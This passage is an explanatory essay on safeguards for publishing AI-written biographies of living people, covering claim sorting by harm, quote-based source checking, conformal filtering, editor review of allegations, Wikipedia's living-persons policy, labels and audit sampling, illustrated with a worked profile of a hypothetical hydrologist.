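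Contacting some living people to confirm a description could harm them. Suppose the directory emails Velting at work to ask whether she took six months off for depression. The illness was another woman's, but a colleague who sees the email may believe it was Velting's. If it had been hers, the email would have revealed it to the colleague. A letter to someone hiding from a violent former partner could show that a stranger had found their address. A victim of a crime may not want to read a machine-written account of it.

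Asking people to check a text about their health can expose or upset them, and medical researchers take these risks seriously even with people who have agreed to take part. For *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals*, the researchers removed identifying details from the transcripts and returned them to participants in sealed envelopes. Twelve of the 15 participants confirmed theirs unchanged, and three made small clarifications. In *Exploring right ventricular function applicability in a prediction model*, a study involving premature babies, the researchers planned to let parents check their interview transcripts but not to send them the later analysis, partly because it might remind them of a difficult time. The owner of a directory knows much less about the people in it than these researchers know about their participants. If a profile contains an unverified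 claim about somebody's health, the owner should delete the claim instead of writing to the person to ask about it.

### Which claims should people confirm?

A single "confirmed" label makes a job title and a denial of fraud look equally reliable. The publisher should instead record which claims the subject confirmed, when she confirmed them, and what other evidence supports them.

| Claim | Value of the subject's confirmation |
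|---|---|
| Which Nora Velting the profile describes | Strong, once the publisher knows who is replying. |
| Her job, education and dates | Usually strong, but a claimed degree or award may need another source. |
| What she thinks now | Strong, though she can change her mind or misrepresent it. |
| What she wrote or said in the past | Useful for finding distortions, but the original text should decide. |
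| Her achievements and influence | Weak, because she has an interest and colleagues may disagree. |
| Criticism or misconduct | Her denial is a reason to check the evidence. It should not be a veto. |
| Undisclosed health, sexuality or politics | Inappropriate to request by an unsolicited message. The publisher should leave the claim out unless it has a strong reason and a lawful basis to include it. |
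| Anything about a dead person | Impossible. Relatives can help with some facts. |

Confirmation works well mostly for short factual questions, which also take much less time than reviewing a whole profile. The directory could ask Velting whether she is the hydrologist who studies the Tessel Dam and whether she still works at the institute. At one minute per person, 10,000 people would spend about 167 hours answering such questions, instead of 2,500 hours reviewing whole profiles. Velting's answers would not reveal the error about the fine unless the directory also asked about it, but whoever checked the court report could compare her occupation and employer with the technician's.

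## What can a publisher do when most of the people named never reply?

In the example of a directory with 10,000 profiles, 8,600 people never check what it says about them. The owner still has to decide what to publish about those people. Several safeguards don't require a reply. It makes sense to apply the ones that take the least work first, because they leave fewer claims for the more laborious ones.

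### Deciding whom to describe

The directory could require two independent sources about a person's public work before generating a page, which would leave the owner fewer profiles to check. Nora Velting would qualify because her institute lists her and newspapers have covered her research on the Tessel Dam. An assistant named only once, in a report's acknowledgements, would not get a page.

This rule prevents all errors about the people it excludes. Several models describe obscure people less accurately than famous ones, so the rule probably removes a larger share of the errors than of the pages. But the assistant loses a page that might have helped her find work, and readers lose whatever was true on it. A chatbot company can't choose its subjects in advance, but if a search found only one page that names a person, the chatbot could link to that page instead of writing a biography.

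### Sorting claims by harm

The directory's software should next split each draft into atomic claims and sort them by the harm they would do if they were false.

| Harm if false | Examples | What the owner needs before publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Job title, year of a degree | One passage that supports the claim |
| Moderate | Views, awards, credit for a discovery | The person's own words for a view, or an independent source for an achievement |
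| High | Crime, misconduct, a surgeon's qualifications | Two independent sources and an editor's approval |

A surgeon's qualifications belong in the last row because a false claim about them could lead to patients being injured, even if it flatters the surgeon. The table doesn't include undisclosed illnesses and similar details because the owner should leave them out of the descriptions.

Sorting directs attention to the claims that could do the most damage, but it doesn't catch errors by itself. Using a model to sort the claims takes little effort, but the model may miss an insinuation, such as "she left the institute shortly after the samples disappeared". The owner should therefore treat doubtful cases as serious and accept some false alarms. Support for this step comes mostly from editorial practice, while researchers have tested the next step directly.

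### Checking the passage

A working link is weak evidence for a claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations, then compared the claims with the cited pages. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. The method was strict, since it applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counted uncertain verdicts as failures.

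More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Some web addresses are also fabricated; *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share at 3% to 13%.

The directory could instead make its model copy the supporting passage word for word. A simple program can then easily catch invented quotations by checking that the words appear in the source. Someone or something still has to judge whether the passage supports the whole claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable by Construction*, using 222 invented medical questions and four clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only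 37.1% of them. The highest rate of full support among the 14 models was 78.3%, from GPT-5 mini.

Usually the quotation supported part of the claim. One answer advised a patient to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning the twelfth week. When another model searched the guideline sections again for missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of the details missing from the quotations were therefore in the guidelines, and Claude Opus 5 had quoted too little. A publisher should search the sources again before deleting a claim that its quotation doesn't fully support.

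The judge in this study was itself a language model. On 70 cases, it agreed with each of two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, but both raters had co-written the paper. Guidelines are also unusually clear documents. In law, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models accepted citations to the right case but the wrong page.

A passage can also support every word of a claim but be about someone else, as the report of the technician's fine is. The directory therefore also needs to require that the source match the subject on something besides her name, such as her employer or her field. This would block the false claim about the fine, but it would also block some true claims from articles that give only a name.

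Finally, the source has to be reliable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, no current benchmark checks every step from a claim to its citation, the cited passage, and the reliability of the source. The owner will have to keep a list of acceptable sources, or the software may rely on a page like the one Thomas Germain wrote about his hot-dog title.

### Quoting views

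The directory should quote people's views directly. Printing Velting's 2019 sentence about the Tessel Dam with its date prevents the changes in strength and scope that a paraphrase can introduce. Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of change in the medical answers they studied, though much less often than added details.

The date protects her if the software misses her change of mind in 2023, because she still wrote the sentence in 2019. The software should look for later statements anyway. It should also copy whole sentences, since a program that only matches words would accept a quotation that left out her condition about the water supply. Quotations take more space than paraphrases and are often harder to read. If someone has published nothing on a subject, the profile should not describe their views on it.

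### Withholding uncertain claims

A publisher that finds no passage adequately supporting a claim can delete the claim. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that does this automatically, using a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. In Zhang and colleagues' test, keeping only the claims that their quotations fully supported would have removed about 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 24% of GPT-5.4's.

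Conformal filtering is a statistical way to choose how strictly to filter claims. A model gives each claim a confidence score, and claims that score below a cut-off are removed. To set the cut-off, the publisher takes a set of biographies whose errors it already knows and finds, for each one, the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim. It then picks a cut-off high enough to work for roughly 90% of them, with a small correction for the size of the set. If new biographies come from the same population, each has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering.

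That guarantee is less useful than it sounds, because a blank page counts as having no false claims. A filter that produced 90 blank pages and 10 wrong ones would meet the target. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on biographies, among other tasks, and found that strict targets often left empty or trivial text. It also found that the guarantee could fail when the known examples came from a different model than the new text. A directory that set its cut-off using famous people and then described hydrologists would run a similar risk. In the same tests, small checking models did as well as large ones with less than a hundredth of the computation.

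A publisher can also withhold whole biographies. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, had a model write 20 biographies of each of 682 people. Their method published one that scored well, or declined to describe the person if none did. At strict targets, the biographies it published were more complete than those produced by deleting claims. But when the researchers included the refusals, an AI judge preferred the biographies that had been heavily edited by deletion. The judge was rating helpfulness to a reader, though, and Velting might well prefer no page to a fragment.

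The publisher can also make a claim vaguer. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, replaced each doubtful claim with the most specific version in which the model was confident enough. They measured how much a claim says by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

> information = 1 − log(people who fit the claim) / log(all people)

Of the roughly 12.4 million people in the public database Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London, which gives "born in London" an information score of 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. Changing London to England therefore keeps about 70% of the information that deleting the birthplace would lose. Across five models, biographies made vaguer in this way had error rates about 21% lower on average than biographies cut to the same amount of information by deleting details. For GPT-5.2 the reduction was 36%.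 The method depends on the model's confidence, so it won't catch errors the model is nearly certain are correct.

Vaguer wording is also the wrong treatment for accusations. "A court fined her for falsifying water samples" would become "she has faced legal difficulties", which is just as false about Velting and harder for her to disprove. The directory should use vaguer wording only for harmless facts and delete serious claims that it can't support.

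### Serious allegations

An editor should read every high-harm claim that remains. This includes opening the source, confirming who it is about, looking for an acquittal or appeal, and deciding whether the matter is relevant to the person's public role. If 2% of the 10,000 profiles contained such a claim, reviewing those 200 profiles at half an hour each would take 100 hours. An editor who only glances at the software's result will add little, and professional journalists missed the false quotations in Ars Technica.

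Wikipedia has the best-known rule for publishing descriptions of people. In 2005, an anonymous user created an article that falsely named the journalist John Seigenthaler as a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The article stayed up for about four months. In 2006, Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, urged editors to remove unsourced claims aggressively, especially negative ones about living people.

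Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy now requires editors to remove unsourced or poorly sourced contentious material about a living person immediately, without waiting for discussion. The rule covers praise as well as criticism, and anyone who wants to restore the material must justify it. An allegation against a public figure needs several reliable independent sources, and the article should include any denial. For less prominent people, editors must seriously consider omitting an accusation of crime unless a court has convicted the person. They may not rely on court records alone.

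The most useful part of Wikipedia's approach for a publisher to copy is the rule that whoever wants to keep a claim must support it. Charlie Savage struggled to persuade Grokipedia that an article attributed to him had never existed. On Wikipedia, anyone who wanted to keep that claim would have had to produce the article.

A program could count sources and reject court records, but those checks would not protect Velting if two newspapers had covered the fine, because the reports would be reliable and the conviction real. Somebody has to notice that the reports concern a laboratory technician, and to decide what counts as "contentious" or "poorly sourced". Wikipedia has volunteers for this, a noticeboard for disputes, and administrators who can lock a page or block a user. They apply the policy to more than a million articles, so it is workable on a large scale. But that figure doesn't measure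 how many errors the policy prevents, and a directory has no such volunteers to apply it.

AI-written text has strained even Wikipedia's system. In its January 2026 post *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, which trains new editors, describes a review of 178 articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. More than two-thirds contained claims missing from their cited sources, and the review occupied about half the staff for a month. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on 20 March 2026 volunteers banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, with some exceptions, after complaints about such text overwhelmed them.

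Wiki Education now removes text flagged by an AI detector from live articles until the contributor quotes the source paragraph behind each claim, according to its July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). It treats a flag as a reason to check the text, not as proof that a machine wrote it. A directory could require its own software to quote a source paragraph for each claim.

### Labels and records

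Each page should state that an AI system wrote it and that the subject hasn't confirmed it. Whether this label is honest and how much it would help in court are separate questions. The label doesn't correct errors, but it stops readers from assuming that Velting or an editor approved the text. It works better beside particular claims than at the foot of the page. Source passages should also appear beside the claims they support, although Zhang and colleagues cite research in which readers took the mere presence of citations as proof.

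The directory should also privately record the passage behind each claim, the date it retrieved the source, the model it used, and any decision by an editor. These records cost little to store, and if Velting complains, the owner can use them to find out within minutes where the claim about the fine came from and which other profiles used the same article.

### Auditing a sample

To learn whether these safeguards work, the owner can have a sample of profiles checked thoroughly by hand. Suppose an auditor picks 300 at random and finds no serious errors. By the same arithmetic as for a chatbot's 299 clean answers, the owner can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the profiles contain a serious error. Among 10,000 profiles, that could mean up to about 100 people whose pages contain an error such as a conviction that never happened.

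If the auditor finds no bad profiles in a sample, the upper bound on the share of bad profiles in the directory is roughly 3 divided by the number checked. To lower that bound to 0.1%, or 10 bad profiles, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 profiles, or about 2,600 after allowing for the limited size of the directory. Ruling out even one bad profile with the same confidence would take 9,500 checks. At 20 minutes each, 300 checks take 100 hours and 3,000 take 1,000 hours.

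It is usually more efficient to have an editor read every profile with a high-harm claim and to sample the rest, mainly to see whether the sorting missed any. For common errors, the owner can also combine a few human checks with many automatic ones:

> estimated error rate = automatic rate for all profiles + (human rate − automatic rate) in the sample

If the software flags 4% of all profiles, but flags 5% of a sample in which the auditor finds errors in 3%, the estimated error rate for all profiles is 4% + (3% − 5%) = 2%. Cowen-Breen and colleagues extended this approach to several automatic checkers with different prices, and got more accurate estimates for the same budget. The approach helps little with false claims that someone was convicted if the sample contains none to compare.

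### One profile from start to finish

Suppose the directory's model drafts this:

> Nora Velting is a hydrologist at the Tessel Water Institute. She has studied the Tessel Dam since 2014. She won a national engineering prize in 2018. She believes that governments should demolish all large dams. In 2021 a court fined her for falsifying water samples.

She has enough of a public record to qualify for a page, so the software sorts and checks the five claims.

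| Claim | Harm if false | Result of the check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her job | Low | The institute's staff page supports it. | Keep |
| The dam, since 2014 | Low | The staff page says "for over a decade". | Make less specific |
| The prize | Moderate | A second search finds no source. | Delete |
| Her view of dams | Moderate | Her paper concerns one dam, and she later withdrew the recommendation. | Quote with dates |
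| The fine | High | The report names a laboratory technician in another country. | Editor deletes |

The directory then publishes this:

> Nora Velting is a hydrologist at the Tessel Water Institute who has studied the Tessel Dam for over a decade. In 2019 she wrote: "The town should probably remove the Tessel Dam rather than repair it, provided that it first secures another source of water." She withdrew this recommendation in 2023. *An AI system wrote this profile. Its subject has not confirmed it.*

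If she did win the prize, the directory has left out something true, and she can supply a source for it later.

### Objections

Some readers will complain that cautious profiles tell them too little, particularly about people with few good sources, and a page reduced to a job title may not be worth publishing. But Velting's new profile is more useful to a town council than the draft, which misstated her advice. In Goren and colleagues' evaluation, human and AI judges generally preferred the vaguer texts to the originals.

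Labels can also push the work of checking onto readers, who have less time than the publisher and usually can't see its sources. That is a good reason not to let a label replace the publisher's own checks. A reader can compare a job title with a quoted passage in seconds, but a manager with a pile of applications won't investigate a foreign conviction, so the publisher shouldn't publish an unchecked conviction even with a label.

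Small publishers that can't afford an editor can still run a small checking model, and they can avoid most of the work an editor would do by leaving out every allegation of crime or misconduct. The directory would then be useless for investigating a corrupt mayor, but that job is better left to newspapers that can afford to do it properly. A publisher that still can't afford to check 10,000 profiles could publish 500.
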